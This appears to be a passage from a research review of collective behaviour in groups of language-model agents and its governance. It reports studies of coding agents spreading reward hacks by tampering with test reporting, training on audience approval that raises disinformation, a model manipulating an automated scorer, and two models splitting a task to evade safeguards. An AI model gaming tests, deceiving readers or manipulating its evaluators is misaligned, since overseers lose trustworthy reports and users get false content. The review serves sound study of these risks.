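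Vaid tested networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one of the two problems used, cheating spread to 30% of the agents within three rounds of the first results, or to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

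The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not apply to related models or other kinds of cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code from a model that had learned to cheat by altering how the test software reports failures. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this trick in up to 85% of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in up to 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

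These results show that the models' training matters, as the sceptics would expect, but also that testing each agent alone would miss most of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time by itself and almost always after seeing one accepted cheat. The habit can also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of those that had started with an empty record, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the habit.

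### Selecting the messages an audience prefers

Selection could in theory do what these checks failed to do, by keeping good behaviour and discarding the rest. The result depends on what the selection rewards. Clark's thought experiment about training new models on Moltbook's best posts would reward whatever readers liked, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a similar process with simulated audiences. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. The training worked as follows:

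1. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each choose the message they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most readers chose and discard the other one.

This method is rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments on the two messages. The prompts instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

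After training, each model competed against its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
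| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models improved at what the selection rewarded. When real people were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Falsehoods also became more common in five of the six rows. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

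The paper's summary makes the trade-off sound larger and more consistent than it was. It reports that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. That is correct for Qwen, but it means disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary leaves out that Llama also became more engaging while its disinformation fell by 28.9%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain and the harm in each pair come from different training runs.

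Some of the changes are also too small to be convincing. Llama's increase in misrepresentation, from 2.3% to 2.6%, amounts to three or four more messages out of 1,024. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ratings of 20 messages for each type of harm. A sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would be as large as many of the rates in the table.

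El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Populist language in campaign messages increased by 19% on average, and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. But disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly.

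The experiment is good evidence that selection for approval can reward falsehood, but not that it always does. Whether false messages win more often than true ones depends on the audience and the task. The trained models also had more training than the originals. Comparing them with a control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the readers' preferences.

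El and Zou changed the models themselves, but votes on Moltbook leave the models unchanged. Their result is therefore better evidence of what could happen if developers trained models on popular posts than of what the site's votes do now.

### Explicit goals and unexpected solutions

Selecting for an audience's approval goes wrong, perhaps unsurprisingly, because approval is a poor substitute for truth. Programs that evolve towards an explicit numerical goal have also surprised their designers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such cases from more than 50 researchers. In some, the fitness function rewarded something other than what its author intended. In others, the programs exploited unknown bugs in the simulation or found better solutions than the researchers had thought possible. Lehman and colleagues chose the cases from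 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they show that such results occur in many kinds of system but not how often.

The problem persists in newer systems that combine selection with correctness checks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, one such system. One cause was a check that only approximated the real requirement. For instance, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the check tests it only at selected points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes with a high score, and the search then builds on it. The paper concludes that the design of the check strongly affects the quality of the results.

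Surprising results can be good, and a search that never produced any would be of little use. A surprising solution is a discovery rather than a cheat if it meets the designer's real requirement, but a fitness function can only measure the requirement as written.

### Which checks help

These experiments did not test the claim that groups can develop shared behaviour without selection or checks, so they don't count against it. They do undermine the assumption that behaviour goes against the designers' wishes because selection and checks are missing. Vaid's agents had a check and El and Zou's models went through selection, yet many of them still did what their instructions prohibited. The urn example supports the narrower claim that, without a good check, a group can keep a wrong answer that its members had enough evidence to correct.

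A check is more likely to help if honest work can pass it. Hu and colleagues give a formula for how cheating spreads along a chain of agents, each of which sees *k* passing submissions from the one before. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent cheats successfully when exactly one of those submissions is a cheat, and *u*₀ the chance that its code passes when none of them is. While cheats are rare, their share of passing submissions is multiplied at each step by about

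*R* = *k*θ₁/*u*₀

If *k* = 5 and θ₁ = 0.06, cheating dies out when 90% of clean attempts pass (*R* = 0.33) but grows when only 20% do (*R* = 1.5). Honest submissions reduce the spread by taking up space where the next agent could otherwise see a cheat. No honest program could pass in Vaid's experiments, so those experiments are close to a worst case. Hu and colleagues also had an agent combine the work of four others, three of them honest, into a final program. The final program almost never included a cheat if at least one of the honest agents had also passed the test.

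A second check helps most if it is independent of the first. The verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats, but most of the verifiers let more through when shown that the code had passed the original test. This resembles the cascade in the classroom, since an earlier verdict reduces the weight a verifier gives to its own reading of the code. The verifiers that stopped nearly every cheat also rejected some genuine solutions.

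Timing matters too, because other agents can copy a cheat as soon as they see it. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Hidden tests would make it harder to write code for one particular case, but they would still reward cheating if they contained the same mistake as the visible ones. None of the 17 experiments used hidden tests or tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record, an easy change, would stop other agents from copying it.

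A correctness check cannot help with a choice that has no correct answer, such as a nickname or most of the opinions in the conformity experiments. A designer who dislikes the group's choice can only substitute their own preference, and a rule enforcing that preference would test only whether the agents obey it.

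## How far the behaviour of such groups can be predicted

One can try to predict whether a group of agents will settle on an option, which option it will be, and what its content will be. On Moltbook, this would mean predicting whether attention will concentrate on a few posts, which posts those will be, and what they will be about. A method that predicts one of these well may be useless for the others.

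### The music market

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the original Music Lab, which Hashemi and colleagues later adapted for agents. Its website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

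The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

The team measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who saw no download counts. They measured its unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share between every pair of worlds. A song with 1%, 3% and 8% of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 2, 5 and 7 points, which average 4.7.

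In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the participants who saw no download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the participants who saw no counts. The ranked column increased both inequality and unpredictability. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

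So a forecaster could have predicted that a few songs would dominate, but often not which ones. Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent, because the worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and the same kind of participants. Knowing more about the songs would not have removed it. Someone who saw only one world would probably have missed the unpredictability, because that world's hits would have looked like the obvious winners.

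### Why larger groups of agents can be more predictable

In the naming game with language models, the winning word becomes easier to predict as the group grows. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (final version August 2026). Their agents choose between two words and remember up to five of their most recent rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each choose one of the two words. An agent can therefore have 1,365 possible memories, counting those of zero to five rounds. The team measured how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The results closely matched games in which the model made every choice.

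GPT-4o chooses the words "White" and "African" about equally often when it has no memory of earlier rounds, but groups of GPT-4o agents favour one over the other.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

(The 2025 version of the paper gave 62.6% for the smallest group.) Wherever large groups could agree at all, the outcome became certain above a certain group size. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while Qwen's QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". The winning word also depended on the model. With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

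Group size can change which word the agents favour. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay", which a test with four agents would not have shown.

Larger groups are more predictable because luck averages out. If every agent starts by choosing at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. In a large group, the result then depends on small, consistent tendencies in how the model reacts to its memories. Adding participants to the music market would not have had the same effect, because they arrived one after another and saw the running totals. The luck of the first few therefore influenced everyone who came later, as in the classroom cascade. Moltbook's agents also arrive at different times and see vote counts, so its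 size alone doesn't make its winners predictable.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues can find the outcome without simulating any agents. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The share changes at the rate

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents that lose memory *k*, and the double sum counts agents that gain it. Agreement on either word is a steady state, and a standard calculation shows whether it is stable, meaning that a group near it would return to it. For most combinations of model and words, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable or agreement on either word is. When both are stable, the outcome is certain only for groups that start with empty memories, and a group with a different history may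 settle on the other word. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither is stable, so large groups never agree.

### Size limits on consensus

Larger groups can also find it harder to agree if each agent has to read everyone's choices. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) used a set-up like the one in the later conformity study. Each agent read a list of everyone's current choices and chose again. The options were random letters, so that none was attractive in itself. The probability of each choice again followed the tanh curve, with *h* = 0. For most models, the majority force β weakened as the list grew. The models' performance on simple counting tasks hardly changed with the length of the list, so miscounting does not explain the weaker force.

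The paper's 2025 version, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gives the condition for full agreement as β > (ln *N*)/2, where *N* is the size of the group. This follows from the tanh curve. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about *N*e^(−2β), which is below one when β exceeds (ln *N*)/2. As the group grows, a model's β falls and the β required for full agreement rises. The estimated size limit is the *N* at which the two are equal.

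| Model | Estimated largest group that reaches consensus |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest group tested |

These limits apply to unanimity, a strict standard. At β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent at any time. That is one agent in a group of 50 and about 20 in a group of 1,000, so the larger group counts as failing to reach consensus even though about 98% of it agrees.

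The limit rose steeply with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend may not predict the limits of current models. The comparison with informal human groups, which usually stay below a few hundred people, is also loose. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read lists of choices.

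In an interview for Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo says that one measured number, the majority force (β), is enough to forecast what a group of agents running on the same model will do. That is reasonable for forecasting whether the group will agree, provided that someone has measured β at the right group size. The 2025 version reports that one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not fit the curve. But β doesn't predict which option will win. The winner is a matter of chance if the options are equally attractive; otherwise, predicting the winner also requires *h* and the starting split.

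### Which human regularities hold on Moltbook

Another way to predict the behaviour of a group of agents is to assume that it will act like a similar group of people. The eight-month study of Moltbook by De Marzo and colleagues shows how accurate such predictions would have been.

| Measure | Exponent on Moltbook | Exponent on human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replies to a post, as its discussion grows | 1.03 | About 1 (Reddit) |
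| Upvotes for a post, as its discussion grows | 0.79 | About 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth in comments, as a post ages | −1.23 | About −1 (Twitter) |
| Comments per post, among the most discussed posts | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |

Replies and the fading of attention on Moltbook are close to the human pattern. Comments and subscribers are very unequally distributed, as on Reddit, but extreme cases are rarer. Taking the power-law exponents at face value, posts with over 1,000 comments on Moltbook are about 17 times rarer than posts with over 100, compared with about 6 times rarer on Reddit.

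Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in its upvotes. When a discussion has ten times as many comments, its post has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only six times as many on Moltbook. The lack of a voting step in the early routine may explain why agents vote rarely, but it can't fully explain this difference. If agents were equally reluctant to vote on every post, upvotes would be lower but still proportional to comments. The cause is unknown, though De Marzo and colleagues ruled out downvotes (only 0.3% of votes), the author's reputation and the age of the post.

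Only some of the patterns lasted. Attention faded in the same way for posts from each month between February and August, so a forecast based on the first month would have held. The number of comments per post closely followed a power law at the launch, but a curve with fewer very large discussions fits the full period better. A forecast based on the launch would have predicted too many very large discussions. The results for replies and fading attention leave out posts with 100 or more comments, which are only 0.5% of posts but have about 62% of the comments.

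### Predicting the content

These statistics don't show what the agents will write. The study of the public wiki, also by De Marzo and colleagues, comes closer because it covers the agents' choice of words. The agents were taking timed tests run by OpenAI and had found that they could leave each other notes on the wiki. Each made up a username from capitalised pieces, such as Sector61ScoutJan12. The team compared the 1,201 names with a simple copying model, in which each name has three pieces and each piece has a 93% chance of being copied from one of the last thirty names and is otherwise new.

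The model reproduces how often the common and rare pieces appear. Its most popular piece appears in 477 names, compared with 432 in the data. It also produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because inventing 7% of the pieces in 1,201 three-piece names automatically gives 252 new ones.

The model predicts that there will be fashions in names but not what they will be. On 17 June, many agents put "Watcher" in their names. A day later "Feb" was popular, and by 20 June the favourites included "Scout" and "OECD". De Marzo and colleagues write that the winners stood out only because they were used first. That is plausible for "Scout", but the most common pieces were "Open", "AI" and "Agent", which were predictable for agents run by OpenAI. The language models' tendencies also affected spelling. Agents that saw only "confirmed" on a page still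 wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Knowing the language models therefore helps to predict the general vocabulary, but not the fashions within it, which depend on which agents happened to write first.

### Outcomes that only a run can reveal

Some outcomes are hard to predict even when chance plays no part. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a system's large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the external conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation.

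Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life. A "glider" is a pattern of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out without running the game that it will have moved 250,000 squares after a million steps. The "R pentomino" also has five live squares, but it grows irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.) Bedau stresses that even a computer of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so this is not a human limitation.

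In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that a state counts as emergent only if predicting it requires simulation and it is also compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing all its parts. Without the second condition, a random-looking jumble of squares would count as emergent just because nobody could calculate it in advance.

Bedau treats chance events as external conditions, so the lack of a shortcut and the unpredictability of chance events are separate obstacles to prediction. Simulation overcomes only the first. Even a perfect simulation of the music market would give only the odds of each song's success, unless it included the order in which people arrived and which songs each of them happened to try. In the largest naming-game groups, neither obstacle remains, because the effects of chance average out and the winner can be calculated from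 the equation for *x*ₖ. Weak emergence is therefore a property of particular outcomes and not of agent groups in general.

### The case for robustness audits

When a simulation is the only way to find out how a group will behave, the details of the simulation matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should test whether a result holds under small changes to the set-up before they claim to have explained anything.

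In the researchers' main example, two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent's persona describes it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, all with the same meaning. The cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted version than with the prose version. The gap due to format was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had little effect.

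Their other example is a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation. The number of posts an agent saw affected how much it interacted with like-minded agents, but the length of its memory did not. Placing agents with different opinions in the best-connected positions changed how strong the echo chambers were, but they formed every time.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the design, such as a different network, from changes to its presentation, such as a differently formatted persona. If a result depends on the design, researchers should limit their claim to the conditions where it holds. If it depends on the formatting, it may be weak evidence about the social process they meant to study. Ye and colleagues also want researchers to test stronger claims more strictly, so a simulation that informs policy would need more checks than one that only suggests a hypothesis.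 This is partly a reply to the objection that full audits cost too much.

The argument concerns simulations of people, and it applies differently when the agents themselves are the subject. Describing people in bullet points doesn't make them less cooperative, so this effect is an error in a simulation of society. But if bullet points do make GPT-5.2 agents less cooperative, a real group of them may behave differently depending on how their owners format SOUL.md, and anyone who wants to predict that group's behaviour has to know the formatting.

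The naming-game results need such an audit too. Flint and colleagues prompt the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" will do, so that the sensitive word pairs are less likely to trigger a refusal. A model choosing for itself might react differently to the same memories.

### What an evaluator could measure before deployment

The measurements that take the least computation need only one agent. An evaluator can describe a group to it, vary the split of opinion in the description, repeat each question many times, and calculate β and *h* from the answers. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to the spread of posts. It measures how one agent responds to what its contacts share, uses network theory to predict whether posts spread, and compares the predictions with full simulations.

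These measurements have to be precise because a small difference in individual agents can mean a large difference in the group. At β = 2, a group can override a preference of at most *h* = 0.266. When the group is evenly split, an agent with *h* = 0.25 picks its preferred option 73% of the time, and one with *h* = 0.28 picks it 75% of the time. Yet a group of agents with *h* = 0.25 can remain with only 10% of its members on that option, while a group with *h* = 0.28 always ends up with more than 99%. Measuring how often an agent picks an option to within one percentage point takes about 7,400 questions, which is feasible for a language model but not for a person.

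Predicting single decisions well doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes predicting recorded decisions one at a time from generating a whole sequence of them. In a generated sequence, each error changes the situation for the next decision. An evaluator should therefore check any forecast based on one agent against some complete runs.

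The values of β and *h* hold only for the prompt and group size that produced them. They may also depend on who the other members are. Dolan describes a related experiment in which models that judged the lengths of lines perfectly on their own began to answer wrongly when told that others had given wrong answers. The models conformed more when the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when they were "kids" or "chatbots".

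An evaluator can also measure how a model responds to every possible memory, as Flint and colleagues did, and calculate which option a large group will choose. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible memories grows. With ten options instead of two, a five-round memory has more than ten billion possible states, and one that contains free text has too many to list. The calculation also assumes that all agents use the same model and that any two can meet.

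For tasks with more freedom, the evaluator has to run whole groups. Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the group-size study, told Quadir of City St George's, University of London, that testing a single group size is not enough and "you have to sweep the range". The evaluator also needs many runs. If 30 runs produce no harmful outcome, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and it takes about 300 runs without a harmful outcome to lower that limit to 1%.

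*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* makes large groups easier to test by having each model write a fixed strategy in advance. Developers can read the strategy, test it against hundreds of others and reject it if it is dangerous. The test covers only agents that then follow the strategy, not agents that make a new decision at each step.

All of these methods require the evaluator to know that there will be a group and how its members will communicate. Each agent on the public wiki was supposed to work alone. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or built the wiki for them, so evaluators had no planned group to test.

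## How behaviour that nobody chose can be governed

A regulator cannot give orders to a group of agents that has no leader and no common goal. Rules can instead apply to the models, to the people who operate the agents, to the platform where the agents meet, or to the group's behaviour once somebody has measured it. Which of these works depends on what causes the behaviour. Retraining a model, for example, does little if the cause is a feed that spreads whatever is popular.

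### Governing the model

Rules for models are the right way to govern behaviour that comes from training. Most safety work already takes this approach, with developers testing a model and adjusting its training before they release it. This works well when a model's habits carry over into groups, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat did in Vaid's experiments.

A test of one model can miss what several do together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even agents that do what their owners want can produce disastrous results as a group. Their report sorts the failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). In one experiment they describe, single models wrote insecure code on request in less than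 3% of attempts, but a combination of two models succeeded in 43%. A person had deliberately split the task between the two, so the result is evidence about evading safeguards, not about groups going wrong by themselves.

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test their agents together before release. They suggest that governments could arrange the tests through their AI safety institutes, since rival companies may refuse for commercial reasons. They also recommend "ecosystem graphs", public records of which products depend on which models and data. These could show that thousands of seemingly independent agents run on the same model and may all fail in the same way.

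### Governing the operator

If people drive the behaviour, the aim is to identify them and deter them from continuing. Hammond and colleagues propose agent IDs, which would help others monitor agents and decide which to trust. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a stricter version. To enter a market, an agent would need an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and so would any agent it created. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

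Moltbook's check through X is much weaker, because one person can open many X accounts. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests proof of personhood as a remedy, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. One existing method relies on links to people who already have the credential, and another relies on an iris scan.

Identity checks help most against spam, which somebody chose to send, and least against conventions, which agents copy from one another. If a thousand agents pick up a bad habit this way, a register will list their owners, but perhaps none of the agents acted maliciously or negligently, in which case none would lose its bond.

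### Governing the platform's rules and ranking

A platform decides what agents see, how often they act and what happens when they break a rule, so it is the right place to intervene if order comes from interaction, engagement or the platform's own instruction file. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats such a place as a "sandbox", a set of linked markets where agents trade. Sandboxes can be designed or arise by accident, and some are more permeable than others, meaning that events inside affect the outside world more easily, and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless people act. They recommend trying small, supervised sandboxes first, such as one that manages a university campus's energy use.

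*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging agents a fee to add text to a shared database. The fee would rise with the text's similarity to existing entries, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate. On Moltbook, this would discourage the repetitive token-minting messages. But it would also penalise agents for following any convention, useful or harmful, because that means writing what others have written. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the fee would require some estimate of each contribution's value.

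Evidence on whether written rules are enough is mixed. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a theory paper, a norm becomes a rule when it has an "or else", a stated consequence for breaking it. In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether the consequence matters. Two agents ran rival firms and chose how much of each of two goods to produce each round. Such agents tend to divide the market, with each firm taking over one good.

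The experiment had three versions, with 90 runs of each. One had no rule, and another put a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied a published set of escalating penalties, starting with a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could earn their way back to lower penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule and in 5.6% of runs with the escalating penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference.

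This result is weaker than it looks, because the program penalised the same two things that the collusion score measures. These are how far one firm dominates each good and how far each firm specialises, and neither directly measures harm to buyers. In the earlier study that the experiment builds on, the price of a good was 100 minus half the total output, and a unit cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50. Competing firms would make 46.7 and 26.7 units, for a price of 63.3. The agents in that study often settled near 80 and 5 units, for a price of 57.5. Buyers would pay less, yet this would count as severe collusion under the score, because each firm specialises more than three times as much as under competition. The ladder clearly changed what the agents did, but it may not have improved the market.

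A written rule worked well in a different task. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, had an agent decide whether to pass a confidential file to another company. A detailed written rule and the best enforced rule each led to no violations in 384 episodes. A single agent made all the choices, so it had no rival's behaviour to respond to. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the agents and the task the same and varies only the rule, a method that could explain such differences.

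The main weakness of this lever is the power it gives to whoever runs the platform. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon. Moltbook's heartbeat.md carries the same risk, as Willison warned.

### Governing the group's measured behaviour

If interaction between agents can produce behaviour that no test of a single agent reveals, someone has to monitor the group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one anonymous expert worries about losing track of millions of agents that produce "emergent patterns/behavior we never foresaw or intended".

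Proposals for governing such behaviour usually draw on financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in a crash that automated traders made worse. A temporary halt in trading followed. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving regulators similar powers over groups of agents in safety-critical areas. Regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, or a cap on the number of agents that interact. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes graded "circuit breakers", which would start with higher fees or slower access for the fastest agents and end with a halt to all non-essential activity.

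These tools suit sudden crises better than conventions. A convention may spread too slowly to trip an alarm set for sudden changes. Pausing the agents wouldn't undo it, because they would return to the same feed and copy the same posts. Restoring an older feed might work, since the agents would then see the old majority.

Capping the number of agents in a group has mixed effects. In the mean-field model with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group of 20 would take about 1/125 as long as a group of 50 to leave a state that its members are biased against, but it would also be more likely to enter such a state by chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Managed Agents framework already limits how many agents can run at once. That limit applies to each session, not across a platform.

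The meaning of a measurement can also be unclear. *52.5% of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement*, a 2026 forum post, checked 1,000 early Moltbook posts for 48 safety-related traits. The sampling error on the 52.5% figure is only about three percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that agents can write about self-improvement without wanting it, so an alarm based on this figure would go off whenever the topic became popular.

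Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and remain secret, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish their rules so that agents can respond to them. Tax authorities combine the two approaches by publishing the rules but not their audit criteria.

Because agents act faster than people can follow, *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. Programs would flag anomalies, a second automated tier could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. The automated tiers may be open to manipulation. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about tricking language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another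 model, and never when it believed the scorer was human.

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines four layers of defence against such failures: market rules, standards for individual agents, monitoring and outside regulation. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed 10% of problems, 0.01% would get past all four. The figure could be much higher if the monitors run on the same model as the agents and share their blind spots.

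The main weakness of this approach is that nobody sees the whole group. On Moltbook, the platform sees the messages, the owners see their agents' private instructions, and the developers know how they trained the models. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that dealing with failures that build up across many deployments will require measures that no party can implement alone.

### What EU law covers

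The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems, and has no category for a population of agents. It divides duties among the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the system built on it and the "deployer" who uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, which have to meet stricter requirements such as human oversight. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must also identify and reduce those risks. This duty comes closest to covering groups, because a provider might have to consider what happens when many copies of its model interact, but it still concerns only the provider's own model.

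Not all of these duties apply yet, because an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed some of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the duties that kept their original dates, including the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The list does not include the requirements for high-risk systems.

On Moltbook, the model developers would have duties for their models. Many owners would have no duties as deployers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The platform writes instructions for agents it neither built nor runs, and this role doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

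Other laws fill some of the gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) lists several, including the Digital Services Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. It also discusses agents whose behaviour drifts after release. A change that the provider anticipated counts as normal adaptation, but other changes may count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. Conventions make this distinction harder to apply, because an agent may act differently after reading other agents' posts even though nobody has modified it.

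### Harm that nobody intended

By mid-2026, no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for the actions of autonomous agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Courts therefore have to apply general principles, and Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties. First, liability often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care, so perhaps nobody is liable if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it. Second, when several agents contribute to a harm, a court must decide how to divide responsibility. Joint and several liability helps with the second difficulty by letting a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, but it doesn't help when nobody is liable.

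*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. Unlike a corporation, Moltbook's agents have no assets or directors as a group, so the law would also have to specify who pays.

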